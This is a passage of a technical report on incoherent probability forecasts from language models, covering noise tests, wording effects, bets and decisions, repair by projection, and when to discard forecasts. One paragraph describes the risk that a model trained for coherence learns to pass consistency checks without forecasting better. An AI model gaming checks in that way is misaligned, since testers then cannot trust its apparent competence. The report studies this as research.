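
### Repeating the question

Suppose the overseer asks each budget question 20 times, and the answers to each have a standard deviation of 0.08. Each average then has a standard error of about 0.018, and the sum of the two averages has a standard error of about 0.025. If the averages are still 0.60 and 0.50, their sum is about four standard errors above 1, and noise can't plausibly explain the excess. For Andrews and Sarkar's model, which nearly always repeated itself exactly, this test would rule out noise immediately. Identical answers don't prove that a model has a settled opinion, though, since it can give a stock answer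 to questions it knows nothing about.

The result also depends on a setting called *temperature*. A language model writes by drawing each word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of candidates, and temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely ones. If a model answers "yes" 75 per cent of the time at temperature 1, it will do so 90 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5, although the model itself hasn't changed. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, suggest using temperature 1, the usual value in training, and excluding no candidates from the draw. An overseer who works through a chat window usually can't choose either setting.

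Noise can even cause a contradiction that averaging does not remove. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and three other models of the time about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that would equal zero if the probabilities were coherent, such as F(A) + F(B and not A) − F(A or B), where F is the model's estimate. The more the plus terms outnumbered the minus terms, the further the sums rose above zero, as they do with people's answers.

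They explain this with a theory of human judgement, the *Bayesian Sampler*. In this theory the judge has a coherent underlying probability θ, imagines *N* instances of the situation, counts how often the event occurs, and blends the count with a prior expectation of one half, whose strength is β. The average answer is

*N*θ/(*N* + 2β) + β/(*N* + 2β).

With eight instances and β = 1, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1, so every answer moves towards one half. A rival theory has no prior but assumes that the judge misreads each instance with probability *d*. The average answer is then (1 − 2*d*)θ + *d*, which is also 0.8θ + 0.1 when *d* = 0.1. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler but concede that their results fit both theories.

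An overseer can use the formula to predict totals. If three rival candidates have underlying chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average answers will be 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, which add up to 1.10 however often she asks. For an event and its negation, the two pulls cancel, so 0.55 and 0.45 become 0.54 and 0.46, which still add up to 1. A pull towards one half can therefore explain totals above 1 for sets of three or more outcomes. It can't explain the budget forecasts, or totals below 1 like those of Qwen3.8-27B in the test with three labels.

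### Changing the wording and the context

Next she writes several paraphrases of the question and asks each one repeatedly. Noise alone would give every wording about the same average. If the averages differ from one wording to another, the wording is affecting the forecasts, though perhaps for a legitimate reason.

An experiment with hearsay shows the difficulty. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely some conclusion about it was. The models were also given a sentence that human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening the conclusion. It began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In each of the 15 set-ups tested, the first wording moved the probabilities in the marked direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points, which would be unlikely if the models made up their numbers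 from nothing. The hearsay wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups.

Hearsay is weaker evidence, so a sensible forecaster would also move less. We don't know how much less, because the annotators recorded only directions. Jhang puts more weight on the answers that moved the wrong way, whose share rose from 9.2 to 11.7 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. Discounting a report should make a forecaster move less, but still in the same direction. But if the movement shrinks while the noise stays the same, more answers will move the wrong way by chance, so I would not call this distortion on the present evidence.

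Jhang also asked the models for five weighted estimates instead of one number. The share of results that were at most 5 or at least 95 per cent fell from 25 to 14 per cent for gpt-6.1-sol and from 42 to 5 per cent for the small model OLMo-2-7B. An average of five estimates is seldom extreme, which explains some of the drop. Still, the new format also made OLMo-2-7B's results move about two thirds less in response to evidence. An overseer who sees the number change this much with the answer format should suspect mistranslation.

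A coherent pair from a single conversation proves little, so the overseer should ask about the two budget events in both orders. If she gets 0.55 and 0.45 whichever event comes first, asking in separate conversations probably caused the disagreement. If she gets 0.60 and 0.40 when passage comes first, but 0.50 and 0.50 when failure does, the model is only fitting the second number to the first, and the original disagreement remains.

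Adding an irrelevant remark to a question is a useful test because the remark doesn't change what the question means, so it can't justify a different answer. The overseer can use Andrews and Sarkar's remark about a phone battery at 70 per cent, then change the figure to 20. If the model's probabilities fall too, the stray number is influencing them. The size of the shift also matters. She can tolerate a distortion of two points, but a shift from 0.4 to 0.7 leaves little reason to think the model had an opinion to distort.

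### Comparing probabilities with choices

If a model has a settled opinion about the budget, its recommendations should also reflect that opinion. The studies seem to conflict on whether they do.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of events on Metaculus. They then gave the models a market price and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event 0.7 and sees it priced at 0.9 should bet against it. Each model chose the side favoured by its own probability at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own probabilities more than half the time. The bets were not random, though, because each model mostly picked the same sides whether it was told to be risk-neutral or risk-averse, with a correlation of about 0.9.

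Consistent bets that disagree with the stated numbers look like mistranslation, but some of the models may simply have bet on whatever they thought would happen and ignored the price. In the example, such a model would bet on the event. Pal and colleagues checked beforehand whether the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin at unfair odds, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models did so perfectly. But the check could not reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier than the other.

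In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid assumptions about the model's goals. They gave four models medical cases and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability captures all the model's information about the patient, knowing the decision as well should not help predict whether the patient has the disease. For example, among patients given a probability of 30 per cent, those the model diagnoses should have the disease no more often than those it doesn't.

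All 16 combinations of model and disease data failed this test, though mostly by modest amounts. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. The second test is whether decisions shift towards diagnosis as the stated probability rises, and only one combination clearly failed it. Failure on the first test is consistent with mistranslation, but noise would also cause it, because if the number and the decision are both imperfect readings of the same patient, each will contain some information that the other lacks.

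Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities obeyed the law of total probability. Models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do well on this check, so a model can act sensibly on its probabilities even when they are incoherent.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Wilder also co-wrote the medical study. They took 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and social science experiments whose results a model had to predict. For each case they collected 16 outputs. Three were assessments of likelihood, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other thirteen were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions came with instructions in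 one of three equivalent forms. For example, a risk-neutral model should act at any probability of 20 per cent or more whether it is told "Screen if the probability is at least 20 per cent", "a missed case costs four times as much as a needless test" or "a bet wins 4 points or loses 1".

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 outputs for a case. The probability of a positive decision had to rise with *z*:

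log-odds of a positive decision = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*, with *b* > 0,

where *a* and *b* are fixed for each type of question. They inferred *z* for new cases from the likelihood assessments alone and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. To score the predictions they used the share of pairs of cases that these put in the right order, for which guessing gives 0.5. The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and weak models much lower. A second hidden number brought no detectable improvement.

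The overseer may not need 16 questions either. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other outputs combined, though the share was much lower for weak models.

This study's newer models and its scoring probably explain some of the contrast with Pal and colleagues' results. A model that overstated every probability in the same way would still rank the cases correctly. All 16 questions concerned the same event, never its negation or its parts, so a model could do very well here and still give 0.6 and 0.5 for the budget. An elderly diabetic and a healthy student also differ so much in risk that almost any system that reads their records will rank them consistently.

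I find the results on decision thresholds more persuasive. GPT-5.6 Terra switched from no to yes close to the instructed probability in all three forms. In weaker models the switching point depended on the form, and they often accepted a bet only at a higher probability. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even these models have something like degrees of belief, though not necessarily probabilities. This is the mistranslation hypothesis, and it suggests that the overseer of a weak model should trust the order of its forecasts more than their values.

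A final experiment makes it harder to separate noise from the lack of a settled opinion. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times, and asked for five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. These models evidently form part of their opinion while they reason. An overseer can apply the same method to the budget by taking one piece of reasoning and asking both questions after it, in separate branches. If the answers now add up to 1, the original contradiction arose because the model reasoned its way to different views in the two conversations.

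### Do language models have degrees of belief?

So far, this report has used "opinion" to mean whatever makes a model's answers consistent with one another. Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence*, and they disagree about whether language models have any.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, that models may well have them, and that the usual ways of measuring them are doubtful. The case that models have credences is that this best explains some of what they do. A model that finds its way around a simulated room, for example, presumably has internal states that represent how likely various layouts are, though perhaps it only exploits patterns in text. Other researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true, and these do better than chance. Keeling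 and Street reply that information about truth need not take the form of a belief, and that a belief need not come in degrees.

Their doubts about measurement apply to each common method. A stated confidence is only one random sample from the answers the model could give. The share of repeated answers that agree depends on the sampling settings, and nobody has explained why this share should equal a credence, even with the settings they recommend. Reading the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" avoids sampling, but this is the probability of a word rather than a credence in a claim about the world.

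Hofweber and colleagues take the opposite view of that last method in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024). They define how strongly a model believes a claim by the next-word probabilities with which it assents to it, and argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not others. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a belief. It should be reasonably accurate and coherent, work the same way across topics, and affect what the model does. On their account, a model that is too incoherent has no beliefs to criticise, whereas Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a standard that a model with beliefs can fail to meet.

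The dispute depends largely on whether a belief has to be an inner cause of behaviour. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its actions well enough. On that view, Smolin and Wilder's results go a long way towards showing that strong models have beliefs on tasks of this kind. Keeling and Street take credences to be real mental states that help cause behaviour, and successful prediction does not prove that such states exist. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything.

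The overseer can act without waiting for an answer. If she bets or budgets on incoherent numbers, she loses money whether or not the model believed them, so the coherence norm applies to her. Keeling and Street make a related distinction between measuring a credence and merely eliciting a probability. A well-calibrated number is useful even if it corresponds to nothing in the model. But she can't tell a minister that the number is what the model "really thinks" without further evidence.

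### A credal set without a belief

A credal set can also describe a model's answers without describing a belief. The set that puts the chance of passage between 0.5 and 0.6 would accurately summarise the two replies even if a random number generator had produced them.

The set describes an imprecise opinion only if it also predicts the model's choices. On every run, a model with such an opinion should refuse both to buy and to sell the ticket on passage at 0.55. A model with a precise but noisy opinion would buy on some runs and sell on others. The overseer can tell these patterns apart only if she offers both sides of the bet and lets the model decline.

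Smolin and Wilder offered only one side of the bet. They note that their weaker models' reluctance to bet could come from risk aversion, but someone who buys only at or below her lower probability would behave the same way. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve their predictions, which is some evidence against imprecision that varies from case to case, but imprecision of a constant width would have looked like a higher threshold for betting. Even a model that refused both sides might do so because its developers trained it to avoid gambling. The overseer should therefore repeat the offer without mentioning bets, and check that the range of refused prices narrows when she supplies good evidence about the vote.

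## Repairing incoherent forecasts

If the overseer's tests suggest that noise caused most of the contradiction over the budget, she can keep both answers and change them only as much as coherence requires. The pair 0.6 and 0.5 lies just off the segment of coherent pairs, and the nearest point on that segment is 0.55 and 0.45. Moving to the nearest coherent point is called *projection*.

The new pair has a better Brier score whatever parliament does. The table adds up the squared errors of the two forecasts:

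| | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget passes | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Budget does not pass | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The penalty falls by 0.005 in both cases, the squared distance between the old pair and the new one (0.05² + 0.05²).

### Why projection lowers the total penalty

The same argument works for any number of events. Let *f* be the list of stated probabilities, *g* the nearest coherent list, and *v* the list of outcomes, with a one for each event that happened and a zero for each that didn't. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per event, and the sum of *f*'s squared errors is the squared distance from *f* to *v*.

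The coherent points form a convex region, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Both *g* and *v* are coherent, so every point on the line from *g* to *v* is coherent too. Imagine walking along this line from *g*. No point on it can be closer to *f* than *g* is, because *g* is the closest coherent point of all. The first step therefore can't bring the walker nearer to *f*, which means that the angle at *g* between the direction of *f* and the direction of *v* is at least 90 degrees. If it is exactly 90 degrees, Pythagoras's theorem gives

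|*f* − *v*|² = |*f* − *g*|² + |*g* − *v*|².

If the angle is wider, the left side is larger still. Either way,

|*g* − *v*|² ≤ |*f* − *v*|² − |*f* − *g*|².

The overseer can therefore be sure, without knowing the outcome, that projection lowers the total penalty by at least the square of the distance moved.

De Finetti discovered the link between coherence and squared errors. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended it to every continuous proper scoring rule. They proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better in every possible outcome, and that no other set matches or beats a coherent set in every outcome. This gives people who never bet a reason to avoid incoherence.

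The improvement can be larger than the minimum. Predd and colleagues consider a forecaster who gives 0.95 to an event E but only 0.55 to an event F that E implies. The nearest coherent pair is 0.75 for both, at a squared distance of 0.08.

| What happens | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.75 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| F only | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

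Some repairs other than projection are also safe here. For example, 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F would score better than the original pair in all three cases. But many coherent pairs are not safe. For the budget, only probabilities of passage between about 0.547 and 0.552 improve the score whether or not it passes. People often repair such numbers by dividing each by their total, which is 1.1 here. This gives 0.545 and 0.455. If the budget passes, the penalty then rises from 0.410 to 0.413.

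### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee covers only the total error of the set, so a single forecast can get worse. If the budget passes, moving the forecast of passage from 0.60 to 0.55 raises its squared error from 0.16 to 0.2025, while the squared error of the forecast of failure falls by slightly more. An overseer who repairs both forecasts but gives the minister only the forecast of passage has no guarantee that the repair made it more accurate.

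The logical relations she assumes must also hold. If she wrongly assumes that the budget must either pass or be rejected, she will change coherent answers of 0.6 for passage and 0.2 for rejection to 0.7 and 0.3. If there is no vote, the total penalty rises from 0.40 to 0.58. The proof does not apply because the actual outcome, in which neither event happens, lies outside the region she projected onto.

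Other scoring rules require other measures of distance. The right measure for each rule is its *Bregman divergence*, the extra penalty someone expects if she believes one set of probabilities but reports another. For the Brier score, this is the squared difference. For the logarithmic score, it gives much more weight to changes near 0 and 1. In the reactor example, with 0.89 for safe running and 0.01 for an accident, the Brier repair is 0.94 and 0.06, while the logarithmic repair is about 0.966 and 0.034. Neither repair can worsen the score under its own rule, but if an accident happens, the logarithmic repair raises the total Brier penalty from the original forecast's 1.77 to 1.87. Someone who cares about rare disasters should therefore choose the scoring rule before repairing the forecast.

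### Reconciling human judges

Researchers repaired people's incoherent forecasts long before language models existed. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students answered coherently, but an optimisation procedure found coherent probabilities close to their estimates.

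Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, extended the idea to panels of judges. Their *coherent approximation principle* pools everyone's estimates and finds the coherent probabilities that minimise the sum of squared changes. If the judges are coherent and all answer the same questions, the result is the ordinary average. If they answer different questions, averaging can create a contradiction that none of them made, as in this example from Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*:

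| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Nearest coherent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.20 | – | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A and B | – | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The averages are incoherent because they make "A and B" more likely than B alone. The coherent approximation assigns both a probability of 0.15. A later version, in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, gives more weight to judges who are more credible.

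Projection finds the most likely underlying probabilities if each stated number is a coherent probability plus an independent, normally distributed error, and the errors are equally large on average. A regular distortion violates this assumption. In the Bayesian Sampler example, underlying chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 became average answers of 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26. Projection subtracts 0.033 from each, giving 0.467, 0.307 and 0.227. These numbers are closer to the underlying ones overall, but the favourite's probability, which was right before the repair, is now too low. Subtracting 0.1 from each answer and dividing by 0.8 would have recovered all three exactly.

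Finding the nearest coherent set of forecasts is NP-hard in general, and Osherson and Vardi's procedure took many hours for panels of reasonable size. The faster algorithm in *Scalable Algorithms* splits the forecasts into small groups of related events, moves each group in turn to the nearest forecasts that are coherent within it, and repeats the cycle. No step moves the forecasts as a whole further from any coherent set. The overseer can therefore stop early without raising the total penalty, though contradictions may remain between events that never appeared in the same group.

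### Repairing one answer with the help of others

In 2024 Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster that applies this kind of repair to a language model. Given a question, it writes related ones, such as the negation, and asks the model for the probability of each. It then finds the coherent prices that would give a trader in their logarithmic market the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the new price for the original question. The program can also run in rounds, each repairing the previous round's answers.

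Using all ten of their checks would take 49 model calls per question in a single round, and about $2,500 per question in four rounds, even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini. They therefore tried only three checks. The table gives their results on questions from news articles after four rounds:

| Checks used in the repair | Negation violations | Paraphrase violations | Conjunction violations | Brier score |
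|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 27% | 20% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 65% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 12% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 39% | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 53% | 18% | 5% | 0.173 |

The program became more consistent on the checks it used, but repairing negations more than tripled violations of the conjunction rule. Accuracy improved in two set-ups and worsened in the other two. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the gains are not reliable.

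This doesn't contradict the theorem, because ArbitrageForecaster returns only one number from each repaired set. That number improves only if the model's answers to the related questions contain useful information. If GPT-4o-mini is worse at negated questions than at ordinary ones, which would fit the table, then mixing in its answer to the negated question makes the original forecast worse. The paraphrase repair works more like averaging several opinions.

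### Repairing forecasts from separate components

Some AI agents divide a forecast among components that each see only part of the problem. One component might give a Republican victory a probability of 0.6 while another gives a Democratic victory 0.6. Each forecast can be coherent on its own, but together they are incoherent because the probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes sum to more than 1. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, proves that coherent components guarantee a coherent whole only if no logical relation between different components' questions further constrains their probabilities.

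Kotawala tested this with four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. Paleka and colleagues' collection supplied 134 groups of questions each for negation, conjunction and disjunction, and the betting site Polymarket supplied 67 groups of rival outcomes. Every model answered each question eight times, and Kotawala averaged each model's answers and made the averages coherent by projection. Kotawala then chose at random which model's answer to use for each question. Repeating this draw four times per group produced 1,876 combined forecasts.

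Contradictions appeared in 94 per cent of the sets of rival outcomes, 66 per cent of the negations, 43 per cent of the disjunctions and 33 per cent of the conjunctions. Many were tiny, and in about half of the cases with known outcomes, the forecasts were at most 0.004 from the nearest coherent point.

The typical size of the contradictions can be predicted from how much the models disagree. Suppose the probabilities of *m* rival outcomes add up to 1 + *e*. Projection normally subtracts *e*/*m* from each, so the squared distance is *e*²/*m*. Each model's own answers add up to 1, and the draws for different questions are independent, so the expected value of *e*² is the sum of the variances of the models' answers. The expected squared distance is therefore the average of these variances. This prediction came within 7 per cent of the results for rival outcomes and negations, and a similar formula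 was as accurate for disjunctions.

When Kotawala replaced the four models with four separate runs of a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the average distance fell to between 22 and 60 per cent of its original value, depending on the type of question. A stronger panel, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, cut the average distance for rival outcomes from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98 per cent of its combined forecasts were still incoherent.

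Projection lowered the Brier score by 0.0137 for negations, 0.0076 for conjunctions and 0.0048 for rival outcomes. For disjunctions the score rose by 0.0027, which could be chance, though Kotawala attributes it to a few questions whose recorded answers broke the "A or B" rule. Because Kotawala scored every forecast in each repaired set, the theorem guarantees an improvement wherever the recorded outcomes obey the assumed relation. The experiment can therefore only measure the size of the improvement and reveal recorded outcomes that break the relation.

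In a separate analysis of 1,770 of the same forecasts, the overall gain was 0.018, larger than the gain for any single type. The two analyses probably calculate the score differently, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. It is clearer that the gain came mostly from forecasts with large contradictions, since the quarter with the largest gained 0.054 and the half with the smallest gained nothing. Kotawala found a similar pattern when repairing one model's own answers, which is closer to the overseer's situation.

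Repairing the forecasts had little financial value for bettors whose rules already made them coherent. On 1,252 bets with exactly one winner, people who split their money in proportion to the forecasts would typically have ended up with about 18 per cent more if the forecasts had first been repaired by projection. With betting rules that already make the forecasts coherent, the gain was about 0.6 per cent and could have been due to chance.

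Kotawala also tried to remove the contradictions between rival outcomes by changing the models' inputs. Adding web search results raised the average distance from coherence from 0.260 to 0.283. Giving each component the full list of outcomes lowered it to 0.066, and having another model combine the answers lowered it from 0.214 to 0.028 in a larger sample. But 53 per cent of the forecasts in the full-list test and 15 per cent in the combining test were still more than 0.05 from coherence, and both methods made some forecasts less coherent. Projection removed every contradiction in about a millisecond.

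The comparison favours projection, as Kotawala acknowledges, because the algorithm receives the logical relations as input while the models have to work them out. Prompting can also succeed. An agent built on a frontier reasoning model could query the components before submitting a joint forecast. It produced no contradictions in 200 attempts but needed almost seven calls per outcome.

### Letting a model revise implausible forecasts

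Projection can't improve probabilities that are coherent but absurd, such as the 8 per cent for a new Russian invasion in Europe and the 7 per cent for a Russian invasion of Austria. FutureSearch has a language model look for sets of forecasts like this and revise them. Here, a sensible revision would raise the first number slightly and lower the second a lot.

The company tested this on nine forecasting agents that had all answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The events had already happened, but the agents could search only a frozen copy of the web from before each outcome. The reviewing model worked through the forecasts in date order, so it never saw questions from later dates.

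The Brier scores of all nine agents improved, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 5 improved most, by 0.0031, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.0027 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.0026. A second agent built on GPT-5.5 improved by 0.0017, and the other five by 0.0003 to 0.0014. These changes are small, but only 0.003 separates second place from fourth on the company's leaderboard. The forecasts that the reviewer changed improved by an average of 0.0048.

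FutureSearch measures inconsistency by the average size of the revisions. The reviewer moved Claude Opus 5's forecasts by 0.96 percentage points per question and Claude Sonnet 5's by 2.04. Opus 5 was also the most accurate agent, and Sonnet 5 the least. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Differences in average revision size were larger than chance could explain for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for differences in Brier scores.

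This correlation could also arise because the reviewer is itself a capable model and may change forecasts that differ from its own estimates, not only those that fit badly with others. If its estimates are good, it will correct the least accurate agents most, however consistent they are. To separate the two effects, FutureSearch could have the same model review each forecast alone and compare the gains. The explanation matters less to an overseer who only wants better forecasts, but nine agents and one set of questions are a narrow basis for trusting a reviewer in other fields.

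The three tests gave different results largely because their procedures differed. Kotawala kept the whole repaired set, so its total score had to improve if the relations held. ArbitrageForecaster kept one answer and depended on the quality of the others. FutureSearch's reviewer could add knowledge that the original forecasts lacked, but it could also have made them worse.

### Preventing contradictions instead

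An overseer may prefer to get coherent numbers in the first place. The simplest way is to ask about all the events in one query, which nearly eliminated contradictions in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, object that a model can then use arithmetic to make its answers add up, even if it knows nothing about the events.

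Their own experiments support the objection. They asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash factual questions and had each model list ten possible answers with a probability for each. They then asked about each of those answers in a separate prompt and, where the probabilities added up to more than 1, divided them by the total. The probabilities from the separate prompts had lower, and so better, Brier scores: 0.270 against 0.337 for GPT-4.1, and 0.262 against 0.511 for Gemini.

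Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) found the opposite in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*. They asked Gemma 2 9B for the probabilities of dice events, such as rolling a 5 and rolling anything else. Asking about both events together made the answers more accurate as well as more coherent. But they also let the model reason first in the joint version, and reasoning can find the correct answer to a dice question. Joint questions may still be worth asking about the budget vote, as long as the overseer doesn't treat probabilities that sum to 1 as evidence that the model is well informed.

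In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues used the model's *embedding* of each question instead of its stated numbers. The embedding is the list of numbers that represents the question inside the model just before it answers. Without using any correct answers, they trained a small neural network to compress each embedding into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They also trained the network to produce the embedding of the complementary question when the sign of the first of these numbers is flipped. That number can then serve as the log-odds of the event, since flipping the sign of log-odds turns a probability *p* into 1 − *p*.

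On 480 new dice questions and their complements, the stated probabilities of the two events added up to a total that differed from 1 by 0.137 on average, compared with 0.038 for the recovered probabilities. But the recovered probabilities were no more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.101 against 0.093 for the stated ones. Dividing the stated probabilities by their total almost eliminated the incoherence and also gave an error of 0.101. Projection would have done better than either method, with an error below 0.093, because the true dice probabilities are coherent and the projection argument therefore applies. Recovering probabilities is interesting as a way to study what models represent, but it requires access to their internals and doesn't yet give the overseer a practical advantage.

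Developers could also train a model to be coherent. Paleka and colleagues suggest rewarding the model for low scores on their inconsistency measures, or training it on ArbitrageForecaster's output. They warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better, and they propose having a second model search for new checks that the first is likely to fail. Even if the training worked, testers would need other evidence of the model's competence, because it would have learned to pass their coherence tests.

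### What repair destroys

The probability pairs (0.95, 0.85), (0.60, 0.50) and (0.20, 0.10) for passage and failure all have the same projection, (0.55, 0.45). A minister who sees only the repaired forecast can't tell whether the model's original probabilities were nearly coherent or both above 0.8.

A larger contradiction can be a sign that a model knows less about the subject. Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge ten possible answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, one at a time. After allowing for answers that meant the same thing, they added up its confidence in all ten. The total should not exceed 100 per cent, but it often did, and it was higher on average for questions that the model had answered wrongly. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that when a model knows little about a subject, reading a claim makes it more confident that the claim is true. For instance,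 it might give a 60 per cent probability that an actor was born in 1980 and a 60 per cent probability that the same actor was born in 1990.

The sign is imperfect, since many correctly answered questions also had totals above 1, and some wrongly answered ones had totals near zero. But it may be the only sign available for a forecast about 2036, which has no outcome to check and no record of similar questions. The overseer should therefore keep the original answers and report the distance between them and the repaired ones. Kotawala gives similar advice and warns that a projected forecast may be confidently wrong where the components disagreed most.

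## When to discard or down-weight an incoherent forecaster

Repairing the model's numbers is worthwhile only if they contain useful information. If they don't, the overseer can reject one of the two budget answers, reject both, or rely less on all the model's forecasts. Each choice requires different evidence, and she also needs a replacement for whatever she rejects.

### Rejecting one answer

A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. In an election example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 per cent and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. The larger margin can't be more likely than the smaller one, so projection moves both forecasts to 0.45. If the evidence supported 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was right and projection made it wrong.

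The table compares projection with trusting only one of the answers. It shows the total squared distance from the probabilities that the evidence supports:

| | Evidence supports 0.40 and 0.30 | Evidence supports 0.50 and 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both answers | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| Project to 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Trust the first, lower the second to 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Trust the second, raise the first to 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

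In the first case, rejecting the bad answer works better than projection, but rejecting the good one is worse than doing nothing. The overseer therefore needs a reason to suspect a specific answer. For example, the model's reasoning may show that it misread a deadline or relied on an old article.

Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to read a forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the forecasts. The revisions lowered the Brier score by 9.3 per cent. When they gave the model only the questions and forecasts, the score fell by 2.7 per cent, about as much as with projection (2.8 per cent). So the reasoning seems to contain most of the information about which forecast to trust.

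The overseer can leave a rejected answer blank. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* deals with panels whose members don't answer every question, so she can still use the model's other answers. Filling the blank with another model's number is riskier, because Kotawala found that answers from different models often contradict each other.

### Rejecting the whole set

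If nothing points to one bad answer, the overseer may consider rejecting both. She should first rule out noise. Instead of repeating each question 20 times, she can use a quicker check from *Beyond Calibration*, which needs only two answers to each. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two answers about an event, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the two answers about its negation, the contradiction to expect from noise alone is roughly

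|(*s*₁ − *s*₂) + (*n*₁ − *n*₂)| / √2.

Suppose the model first gives 0.60 and 0.50 for the budget, then 0.58 and 0.49. The formula gives a noise estimate of 0.021, so the original contradiction of 0.10 is about five times the noise. The study found the same average ratio for Jev over 480 pairs of questions, but an estimate from a single pair is very rough.

A forecaster's numbers can contradict each other by much more than noise would explain and still yield a useful forecast. Whether to discard that forecast depends on what would replace it. Suppose parliament has passed 80 per cent of past budgets on time. The overseer could use this *base rate* of 0.80 instead of the repaired forecast of 0.55. Under the Brier score, the better choice is whichever number is closer to the probability that the evidence supports, so the base rate is better only if that probability is above the midpoint, 0.675.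 The model's forecast may reflect news of a coalition crisis that makes this year unusual, and discarding it would lose that information.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that always forecasting the correct base rate *b* gives an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.16 for a base rate of 80 per cent and 0.0475 for one of 5 per cent. If the model's repaired forecasts score worse than *b*(1 − *b*) on similar past questions, the base rate is the better choice.

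She should make the comparison separately for rare events, because an overall average can hide skill at predicting them. The same paper gives an example with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50 per cent and 50 that have a base rate of 5 per cent. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but matches the base rate on the other questions scores 0.125 overall. One who used the base rate for every question would score 0.149, which is not much worse.

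If a prediction market covers the question, its price is a stronger alternative. *The copier line*, a forum post, compares 527 entries on ForecastBench with the market prices for the same questions. Of these entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The overseer can also give the minister no forecast, but the minister will still have to make a decision.

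### Does incoherence predict inaccuracy?

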